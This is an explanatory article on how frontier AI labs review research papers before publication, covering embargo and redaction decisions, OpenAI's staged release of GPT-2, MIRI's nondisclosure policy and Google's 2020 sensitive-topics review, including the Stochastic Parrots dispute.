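# How frontier AI labs review research papers before publication

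## What a research paper gives away and what a reviewer can decide

Prepublication review is the process by which a company decides whether a research paper may be published and in what form. Companies in many industries do this, mostly to protect patents and confidential data. At a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of its time, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic), reviewers may also have to consider what strangers could build with the paper's contents. Peer review is a separate process in which outside researchers judge whether a paper is good enough for a conference or journal. A good paper may never reach peer review because it lacks sign-off, the approval it needs to leave the company.

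Labs' review of papers before publication is in tension with the field's openness. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) describe strong norms of openness among AI researchers and cite the backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They also point out that researchers never fully followed these norms. Few researchers or labs always publish a system that anyone can run, and many papers lack the data, models or code needed for a straightforward replication. Authors were already choosing what to leave out, often for practical or commercial reasons.

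### What each part of a paper saves a follower

Suppose a team at a frontier lab finds that ordering training data in a certain way produces an equally good language model with 30% less computing power, or compute. The team's paper is capability-sensitive, meaning that its content could help others build more capable AI systems, whatever the team intended. They might have been safety researchers who wanted cheaper test models. The reader who matters most here is a follower, a developer that is behind the leading labs and can use their published results to catch up.

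Even the bare claim that the method works is useful to other labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab makes a breakthrough and the others realise they can do it too and put effort into reimplementing it. The essay's example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). Several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Some of them may have been close already, so the example doesn't show how much the claim itself helped. Still, a follower who reads only the abstract of the invented paper learns that a large saving exists and to look for it in data order.

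The method may be very short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time and gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as his impression. A paper can also give away the training settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the point in the run when training moves from easy data to hard. Another lab that has the method but not the settings must search for them with trial runs, and settings that suit a small model may fail on a large one.

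A paper can also give away failed attempts, which authors often leave out and which may have cost more than the success. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three developers divided their research budgets. The final runs that produced released models took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other work. If the invented team tried forty orderings and one worked, a list of the other thirty-nine would save a follower a good deal of that spending. The list would help most if the lab had cut the method from the paper, because knowing that one ordering worked and which ones failed would narrow the search.

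How much followers save is less clear. A company that copies what works should be able to skip experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) help different people than a paper's ideas do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not discover it on their own. This zone differs for each part of a paper. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and weights help those who cannot pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about people who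 want to do harm, but the same reasoning applies to labs trying to catch up. A lab that publishes its method and withholds only the weights therefore does little to slow a well-funded rival.

### Four decisions, one of them final

A reviewer can release the paper as it stands, embargo it, redact it, or withhold it. An embargo delays publication of the finished paper for a fixed period. Redaction removes some of the content, such as the settings, before publication. Withholding keeps the result private with no release date set. A lab can also combine these options in a staged release, where it publishes a model or result in parts and makes a new decision before each one.

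Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, give a finer set of options, which separates what a lab releases from when and to whom. One option for timing is "periodic evaluation", in which the lab holds the work and reassesses the risk at intervals, say every two months. Another is "evented release", in which the lab waits for an outside event, such as another group's replication. Withholding the data-ordering paper and reassessing it every two months is quite different from withholding it and forgetting about it, but outsiders can't tell which a lab is doing.

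Release is the only one of these decisions that no one can undo. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe that a lab can publish withheld information later but cannot take back what it has published, and that trying to hide it again may make things worse. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement an "access ratchet". This asymmetry is a reason to wait when a reviewer is very unsure what effects a paper would have.

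The argument for waiting will be as good next month as it is today, so a reviewer who always finds it decisive will never publish anything. While a paper waits, another group may get the credit, and outsiders lose months in which they could have been checking the work. An embargo at least has an end date, when someone has to argue for more delay, whereas withholding a paper leaves whoever wants to publish it to argue for its release.

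A lab can restore a passage it has redacted, but it cannot remove one that people have already read. Redaction can also fail because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that look harmless combine into a harmful one. If the lab cuts the settings from the data-ordering paper in June and another of its teams prints them in an unrelated paper in October, a patient reader can put the two together. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time would miss this.

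### Four reasons that lead to the same decision

Acceleration risk is the risk that a publication speeds up AI capabilities progress outside the lab. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons to worry about it. Open publication helps the least cautious developers along with everyone else, and a tight race pressures all developers to cut back on safety. They concede that the argument relies on the leading labs being relatively responsible. This is a big assumption, because those labs are the ones applying the argument.

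The second reason is misuse, since someone may use the result to do deliberate harm. Publication can also help defenders. It often does in computer security, because a vendor who learns of a flaw can usually patch it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the security value of publishing will be negative in a significant fraction of AI cases. A reviewer who cites misuse or acceleration is treating the paper as an infohazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm.

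The other two reasons concern harm to the company. A paper can give away a commercial advantage, or it can damage the company's reputation, for example by showing that its product fails a test that a rival's passes. The commercial motive is older. In the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons, and noted that people in AI who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property.

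The data-ordering paper raises all four concerns. Any follower, including one with no safety staff, could train a better model on the same budget. A criminal group might be able to afford a model of its own. Competitors could lower their prices. If an appendix showed that the new ordering makes the lab's current model more willing to give dangerous advice, that would look bad in a headline. A six-month embargo is a sensible response to any of these concerns, so no one can tell from the embargo alone which one motivated the reviewer. Whittlestone and Ovadya recognized this problem in 2019, when they called for established processes so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

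In 2023, Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* relayed a report that Google would publish AI papers only after it had a chance to build their findings into products. It also quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who defended his company's growing secrecy by arguing that very powerful AI would be too potent to open-source. Both companies were sharing less, Google for a reported commercial reason and OpenAI for a stated safety reason. Both motives can also apply to the same sentence of a document. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, a person with knowledge of labs' past dealings with outside evaluators says that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

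The date a lab publishes a delayed paper may be better evidence of its motive than the delay itself. If the paper comes out the week the lab launches a cheaper product, a commercial motive seems more likely, though a lab worried about misuse might choose the same week because its safeguards would be ready by then.

### How much time an embargo buys

Suppose a lab embargoes a paper for *d* months, and a follower would find the result without help after *r* months. If *r* is shorter than *d*, the follower finds the result on its own, *r* months later than if the lab had published immediately. Otherwise it reads the paper when the embargo ends, *d* months late. The delay is therefore min(*d*, *r*), the smaller of the two.

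Nobody at the lab knows *r*. A simple assumption is that it follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, which amounts to saying that the follower's chance of finding the result is the same every month, however long it has been looking. The probability that it is still ignorant after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/*m*). Adding that up from month zero to month *d* gives the expected delay:

*m*(1 − e^(−*d*/*m*))

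Press reports put the length of an embargo at Google DeepMind at six months (*d* = 6). With that embargo, the expected delay is about 4.7 months if the follower would need a year on average (*m* = 12), and about 2.6 months if it would need three months (*m* = 3). Doubling the embargo to a year raises the expected delay to 7.6 months for the slower follower, but only to 2.9 months for the faster one. The expected delay cannot exceed *m*, even if the lab never publishes the paper.

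These numbers are illustrative, and real catch-up times are a poor guide to *m*. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better language model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published it in May 2020, and Meta AI completed the first successful explicit replication after 23 months. But both could read OpenAI's paper, and *r* is supposed to be the time a follower needs without one. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is a somewhat closer example. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team got fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. However, that team knew it could be done, and followers wouldn't know that about the result in an unpublished paper.

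There is usually more than one follower. If four search independently and each would need a year on average, the first succeeds after three months on average. If that one publishes, the lab is in the *m* = 3 case, even though each rival looked a year away. This is a numerical version of the familiar excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think reviewers should leave that excuse out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The model gives their point some support, because *m* depends partly on what other labs publish. If each lab publishes because it expects the others to, their publishing keeps *m* short.

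The formula omits leaks and staff moves, though Epoch AI counts gossip between researchers and moves between companies among the ways innovations spread. If the data-ordering trick would leak after twelve months on average, independently of the follower's own search, the expected delay from a six-month embargo falls from 4.7 months to 3.8 in the *m* = 12 case. The formula also gives a month's delay the same value whichever follower is delayed. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, so delaying a follower that far behind may change little at the frontier.

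The formula also leaves out the lab's own losses. Wasil and colleagues note that outside researchers find bugs. A lab that embargoes a mistaken result may spend six months building on it. If the result is about safety, everyone who relies on it loses too. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, that developers routinely withhold the material needed to check claims that a model is safe enough to release, and that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

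### Evidence about a confidential process

Labs make these decisions in private, and the sources on them differ in what they can support. A published policy is good evidence of what a company professes. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed the potential for abuse before sharing research, and listed factors such as the scale of benefit against downside, the uniqueness of the work and the options for mitigation (quoted in Whittlestone and Ovadya). This statement establishes that Google claimed to have a review and had criteria for it, but not how many papers the review stopped or whether two reviewers would have applied the criteria alike. An on-the-record statement by an executive, such as Sutskever or Amodei, is good evidence of the reasons the company wants to give.

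Unnamed employees can reveal rules that a company has never announced, and much of what outsiders know about practice comes from them. Their accounts are weaker evidence of a company's motives and of how often something happens, since a researcher knows what happened to her own paper and perhaps a few colleagues' papers, and those with a grievance have more reason to contact a journalist. The strength of a report also depends on how many people the reporter spoke to, whether the company replied, and who did the original reporting. Fox Business, for example, relayed a *Washington Post* story that relied on people familiar with a meeting, so both articles rest on the same sources.

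In October 2026, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The contract is better evidence than these statements, and it establishes that such a clause exists. But it doesn't show how often a lab has invoked the clause, and it governs outside evaluators, so it is only indirect evidence about how a lab treats its own researchers' papers.

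Published papers and reports are also evidence of how labs review research. Anyone can compare a paper's date with a product launch or see which paragraphs are redacted. But an outsider can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret, a danger or an embarrassment without reading the redacted text.

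## 2018–2020: OpenAI announces less publishing and stages the release of GPT-2

At the start of 2018, AI researchers published by default. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that February, Brundage and colleagues wrote that researchers put much of their new work online, sharing anything from a rough outline of a system to its source code. They thought this helped research by letting people build on each other's results, but also gave better tools to anyone who wanted to do harm. They therefore suggested an exception for areas of special concern, where work would go through "pre-publication risk assessment".

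Under this proposal, someone considers what would happen if a capability became widely available, and uses that judgment to decide whether and how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues showed openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), to source code with a trained model and tutorials. Each step lowers the skill a reader needs to reproduce the capability. Their example was software that imitates a particular person's voice. They thought that publishing it in full might be too risky because it could be used for fraud, though they acknowledged that it could also help people who test defences.

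Brundage and colleagues made the proposal tentatively, asking whether such assessments would be premature and whether anyone could tell in advance which capabilities were likely to be abused. They argued more firmly that people who restrict publication should state their reasons publicly, so that others can judge whether the real motive is competition. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, already worked at OpenAI, and Brundage joined later. A year after the report came out, all three put their names to OpenAI's decision on GPT-2.

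### A forecast from OpenAI and a rule from MIRI

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. In it, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which then included publishing most of its research, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This prediction was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

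This sentence is a forecast, and nobody could have used it to review a paper because it has no threshold and no reviewer. It also leaves unclear which danger OpenAI had in mind. "Security" suggests misuse, but elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI worries that late-stage AI development could become a race with no time for precautions, which is closer to acceleration risk. The sentence doesn't include commercial advantage as a reason to publish less. And if a paper is both safety research and capability-sensitive, the sentence gives reasons both to share it and to withhold it.

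The strictest early publication rule came from outside the large labs, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI announced in its *2018 update* (November 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

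One of MIRI's reasons was a form of acceleration risk that is hard for any reviewer to assess. MIRI compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It guarantees that errors stay within limits but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a similar safety result would be harmless. Probability theory can't itself recognise a photograph of a cat, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own results would resemble, so it concluded that it should delay releases, possibly for a very long time. It conceded that the worry matters less if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, since its theories would then have little time to influence anyone, but it was too unsure that they were close to rely on this.

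The other main reason was to help MIRI's researchers think more freely. Some said they had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. The new rule let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to share it outside MIRI. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions. MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, outsiders would offer less criticism, and donors would have less to judge it by. *2018 in review*, published in May 2019, described the policy as covering MIRI's research overall.

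### What OpenAI kept back in February 2019

OpenAI acted on its forecast ten months later. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

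OpenAI said it made this decision because it thought people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less and said the decision might be an early instance of the concerns in that sentence. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

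OpenAI restricted the GPT-2 model but published the research behind it. The paper described how OpenAI had built GPT-2 and included its hypothesis that performance would keep improving with more computing power and data. For a lab trying to catch up, that hypothesis may have been more useful than the model's weights.

### Four stages in nine months

OpenAI released the four sizes of GPT-2 from smallest to largest. It first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million. It released the largest on 5 November, according to the AI news site Synced (2019).

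| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text and a baseline for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, a detection model and an updated report |

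In May, OpenAI listed the factors behind its decision to release the second model, which included how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help this took, how soon others would replicate and publish the work, what use or misuse OpenAI had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. The list is sensible, but OpenAI didn't weight the factors and said it was still uncertain about some of them, so two reviewers could have used the list and reached different decisions.

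Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, sorts potential attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to program a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but it found only a few explicit plans and no sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. They acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would probably not detect misuse by a state.

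Four universities and institutes studied the larger models under contract or through a secure interface. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after further training on a specialised subject. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre trained versions of GPT-2 on writings promoting four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that these models could produce synthetic propaganda.

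The Cornell team measured how credible people found GPT-2's text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August, reports that 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better samples, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, Cornell had credibility scores for each size: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model.

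A weakness in that reasoning is that OpenAI compared the full model with one it had already released, and a lab that releases larger models in small enough steps can always say the last step was small. Compared with the 355-million model, the largest public model until August, the full model gained 0.84 points, more than four times its gain over the model OpenAI chose for comparison. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million model could still change its plan, but it never said how bad a finding would have to be to do so. The Middlebury result showed that extremists could misuse the model, and OpenAI released it after seeing no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

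### The replications

Other groups were catching up during the staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his replication, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

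Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*, and released its weights in August, after OpenAI's third stage. They wanted others to be able to build on it, and they objected that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted to show that this work doesn't take an elite lab. To train the model, they had to rebuild the dataset, which OpenAI hadn't released. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that their version, OpenWebText, was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

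It took about six months for a model of GPT-2's full size to become public. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 before August but none had released a full-size version, which suggests that OpenAI's example, or its conversations with them, contributed to the delay. OpenAI's decision to hold back its own model for more than two months after the Brown release is harder to defend, because anyone could already download a close equivalent. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

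Solaiman and colleagues had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and wanted the field to develop frameworks for doing so. They asked for easier ways to share unreleased models with outside researchers, since each contract had taken a long time to negotiate and each extra partner made a leak more likely. They also wanted labs to talk to each other before publishing, because OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups' replications had progressed. They expected staged release to hinder mainly attackers of low or moderate skill.

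Staged releases carry a risk of leaks. When Stability AI tried one for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Who made the decision

OpenAI published its reasons and the dates of each stage, but not who approved the release. Seven people signed the February announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Radford, Wu, Clark and Brundage also signed the May update, with four others. OpenAI thanked people who had commented on a draft of the announcement, including its co-founder Greg Brockman and several outsiders. One of the outsiders was Allan Dafoe, who later wrote, with Toby Shevlane, the analysis discussed below.

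A list of authors is good evidence of who was willing to defend a decision in public, but weaker evidence of who had the power to make it. The record of the GPT-2 decision is fuller than for most decisions of this kind, but OpenAI's announcements don't show whether one executive or a group decided, whether anyone objected, or whether Radford and Wu, who had worked on the model, could have released it against the wishes of the others.

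### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Many prominent researchers attacked the decision in February. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The Brown replication supports the charge of futility. The press attention that OpenAI received does not show whether it was disingenuous, because either a publicity campaign or an honest warning could have drawn that attention.

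Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model later in 2019, he accepted that such models carried dangers but argued for more openness so that researchers could study them and guard against misuse. Another objection was that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. That was a fair description of GPT-2 but not of later models. Salesforce's model and Grover, a fake-news generator that University of Washington researchers built to study the threat, both let users specify things like an article's title.

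OpenAI found little misuse afterwards. This may mean that the original warning was exaggerated, but it could also mean that the delay worked or that OpenAI couldn't observe the misuse that occurred. Looking back in 2024, Clark emphasized how hard it is to predict the severity of future harms, and called this a big problem when people use imagined risks to justify policy in the present (Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*).

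Critics also argued that withholding the weights harmed science. Researchers who can't get the weights can't check the claims or build on the work, and if labs generally withhold them, control over AI may concentrate in a few wealthy organisations. OpenAI's partnerships only partly met this objection, because they covered four institutions that OpenAI had chosen. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that partners may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It therefore suggests that a neutral board choose the partners, one of several later proposals for outside review.

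OpenAI had conceded the main factual point in its first announcement, where it said that some researchers could reproduce the model. It argued that the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else time to prepare. It also argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing dangerous work, and that it was better to start practising. Someone who thinks GPT-2 was harmless can accept that last argument, but it means OpenAI was holding back the model partly to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

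### When publication helps defenders

OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in software tell the vendor first and the public later. Critics used the same comparison to argue against the approach. Gokaslan pointed out that the delay in computer security is often only about a month. Grover's creators argued that attackers would build their own models and that defenders need to know how an attack works. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe explained why they doubted the comparison.

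They split the effect of a publication into what it gives attackers and what it gives defenders. Attackers gain most if they are capable enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. They gain less if they would have learned of it from one another, or if the paper provides only one of many things they need. Defenders also gain little if they already had the knowledge. Their gain further depends on how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

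Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates can deliver the patch to millions of machines. Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country make a nuclear bomb without helping other countries protect themselves from one.

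Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. It is as hard to stop readers from assuming that a person wrote a text as it is to stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Telling the public to be suspicious may also make people stop believing true reports.

A detector would be the closest equivalent to a patch, but OpenAI's best one caught only about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or better. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five of every six flagged articles are human-written. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven is. Attackers can also filter their output through a public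 detector and post only what it misses. When Grover's creators tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

Another reason to expect defenders to gain less is that they are often large technology companies, such as Facebook, whose AI researchers could have worked out the finding without the paper, while many attackers could not. This part of the argument is weakest when the attacker is a state with good researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the decision should be based on all likely attackers, most of whom have less talent and computing power than a state.

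The paper considers only how publication affects deliberate harm. It leaves out the benefits to science and the economy, which it says could outweigh a loss of security, so a reviewer might accept the whole argument and still approve publication.

### What carries over to acceleration risk

Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the wider effects of AI spreading, so using their analysis for acceleration risk goes beyond what they claim. About half of it still applies, and the considerations about the attacker carry over almost unchanged to a follower. The *r* of the embargo calculation is how soon the follower would find the result on its own, and whether it has the staff and computing power to use the result matters as much as it does for a criminal. Their advice to judge a line of research by what it will lead to, not by the faults of one paper, applies even more strongly, because a method that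 saves little today may save a great deal in a larger model. MIRI took the same point further when it worried about probability theory.

The argument about defenders applies mostly to misuse. If a paper helps a rival train a better model, no vendor can issue a patch, and a detector for machine-written text is no help. A six-month delay is useful against misuse if someone builds a defence in that time. If the concern is that a paper will accelerate AI development, the extra time is itself the benefit, and its value depends on what safety researchers do with it.

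The closest equivalent to a defender here is a safety researcher who could use the same paper to make powerful models less dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe touch on this in an appendix on unintended harm, where the concern is careless developers and the remedy is to fix the technology itself. But one lab may employ both the careless developer and the safety researcher, and a reviewer can't publish to only one of them. This case also lacks the most reassuring feature of the computer security comparison, a vendor who gets the information first and has every reason to fix the problem.

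The staged release of GPT-2 did little to keep the research from accelerating AI development, because the labs best able to build a larger model had the paper from the first day. Four years later, in its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the method as well as the model.

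## 2020–2021: Google's sensitive-topics review and the dispute over who decides

OpenAI publicly explained why it held back GPT-2 but did not say who made the decision. Outsiders know more about how Google reviewed papers in 2020, because employees leaked internal documents and one dispute over a paper ended in public. The dispute took place in Google Research, which included Google Brain, then the company's best-known AI lab. DeepMind was a separate company also owned by Alphabet.

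Google reviewed every paper its researchers wanted to submit outside the company. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the standard review was meant to catch problems such as disclosing trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics". The main source is Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), which Insurance Journal also ran in full as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The reporters used internal webpages and correspondence as well as interviews, so the article is stronger evidence than most accounts from unnamed staff. They couldn't date the webpage that explained the policy, but three employees said the policy began in June. Google declined to comment.

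The policy asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics, including face and sentiment analysis and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list had dozens of other topics, some of which concerned Google's own business, such as bias in its services, recommendation systems, location data and self-driving vehicles. Others were industries (oil, insurance, telecoms and home security), countries (China, Iran and Israel), or controversial subjects such as religion and COVID-19. Google's stated reason was that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

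Managers had hesitated over such papers before Google had a list of sensitive topics. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Google held up its first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while employees debated whether the company should discuss the subject publicly at all. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google in 2016, chose smile detection for her first paper there partly because smiles are pleasant, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to discuss gender and race.

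### What reviewers asked authors to change

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In the summer of 2020, a senior manager reviewed a paper on recommendation systems shortly before publication and told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, but in the published paper they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

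Another paper, on understanding foreign languages, had mentioned mistakes made by Google Translate. A source told Reuters that the authors softened the reference at the reviewers' request.

Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about a third paper. The researchers had found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Their draft described how this could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. They removed the discussion of legal risks, and Google published the rest. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email about lawyers' changes to what appears to be the same paper, and compared them to "Big Brother stepping in". According to Simonite, he wrote that the changes played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology.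 Google could defend the legal cuts on the grounds that the researchers weren't lawyers and that a passage about infringement under Google's name might help someone sue the company, but those grounds don't justify playing down the findings.

None of this shows how often reviewers intervened, because Reuters could find only the cases that employees were willing to talk about. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects.

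### Why a reputation review bears on capability-sensitive papers

The sensitive-topics review screened papers for reputational, legal and policy concerns. Reuters found no sign that reviewers asked whether a paper would help another developer build a better model. The hypothetical data-ordering paper described earlier, whose method cuts training costs by 30%, covers none of the topics Reuters listed. At Google in 2020, the standard trade-secret check would probably have been the only obstacle to publishing it.

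Like Google, a lab that wants to control acceleration risk has to decide which papers get extra scrutiny, when the scrutiny starts, who carries it out and what they can demand. Google chose papers by topic, involved departments outside research, started the review before the research began, and let managers ask for changes until shortly before publication. A lab could use the same process with a different list of topics, starting with "training efficiency".

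The new list would probably work less well than the old one, because acceleration risk depends more on what a team finds than on what it studies. A project on how to order training data may save a lot of compute or none. Reviewers would have to read every efficiency paper, and they would still miss a safety paper with a useful training trick in its appendix.

Early consultation can spare a team a year of work that the company would never publish, but it lets the company discourage a study before there is a finding to suppress. Outsiders then can't compare a draft with the published version, as Reuters did with the recommendation paper, because there is no draft.

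The reviewers would also have to change. A public relations team can predict headlines but can't estimate how much compute a paper would save another lab. Engineers on product teams could, but they have a commercial interest in keeping that saving from rivals.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Mitchell. In September 2020 she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". With several colleagues, they surveyed known problems with large language models, such as the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of documenting bias in huge datasets. The paper included no new experiments. Google already used one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

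Gebru told Dean, the communications department, and Marian Croak, an executive on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, about the paper early. Croak asked for a copy. In an email to colleagues, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment. She had told the public relations and policy staff before writing it, and in two months they had only asked for updates.

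Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, according to Vice. The authors then sent it to a conference. On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

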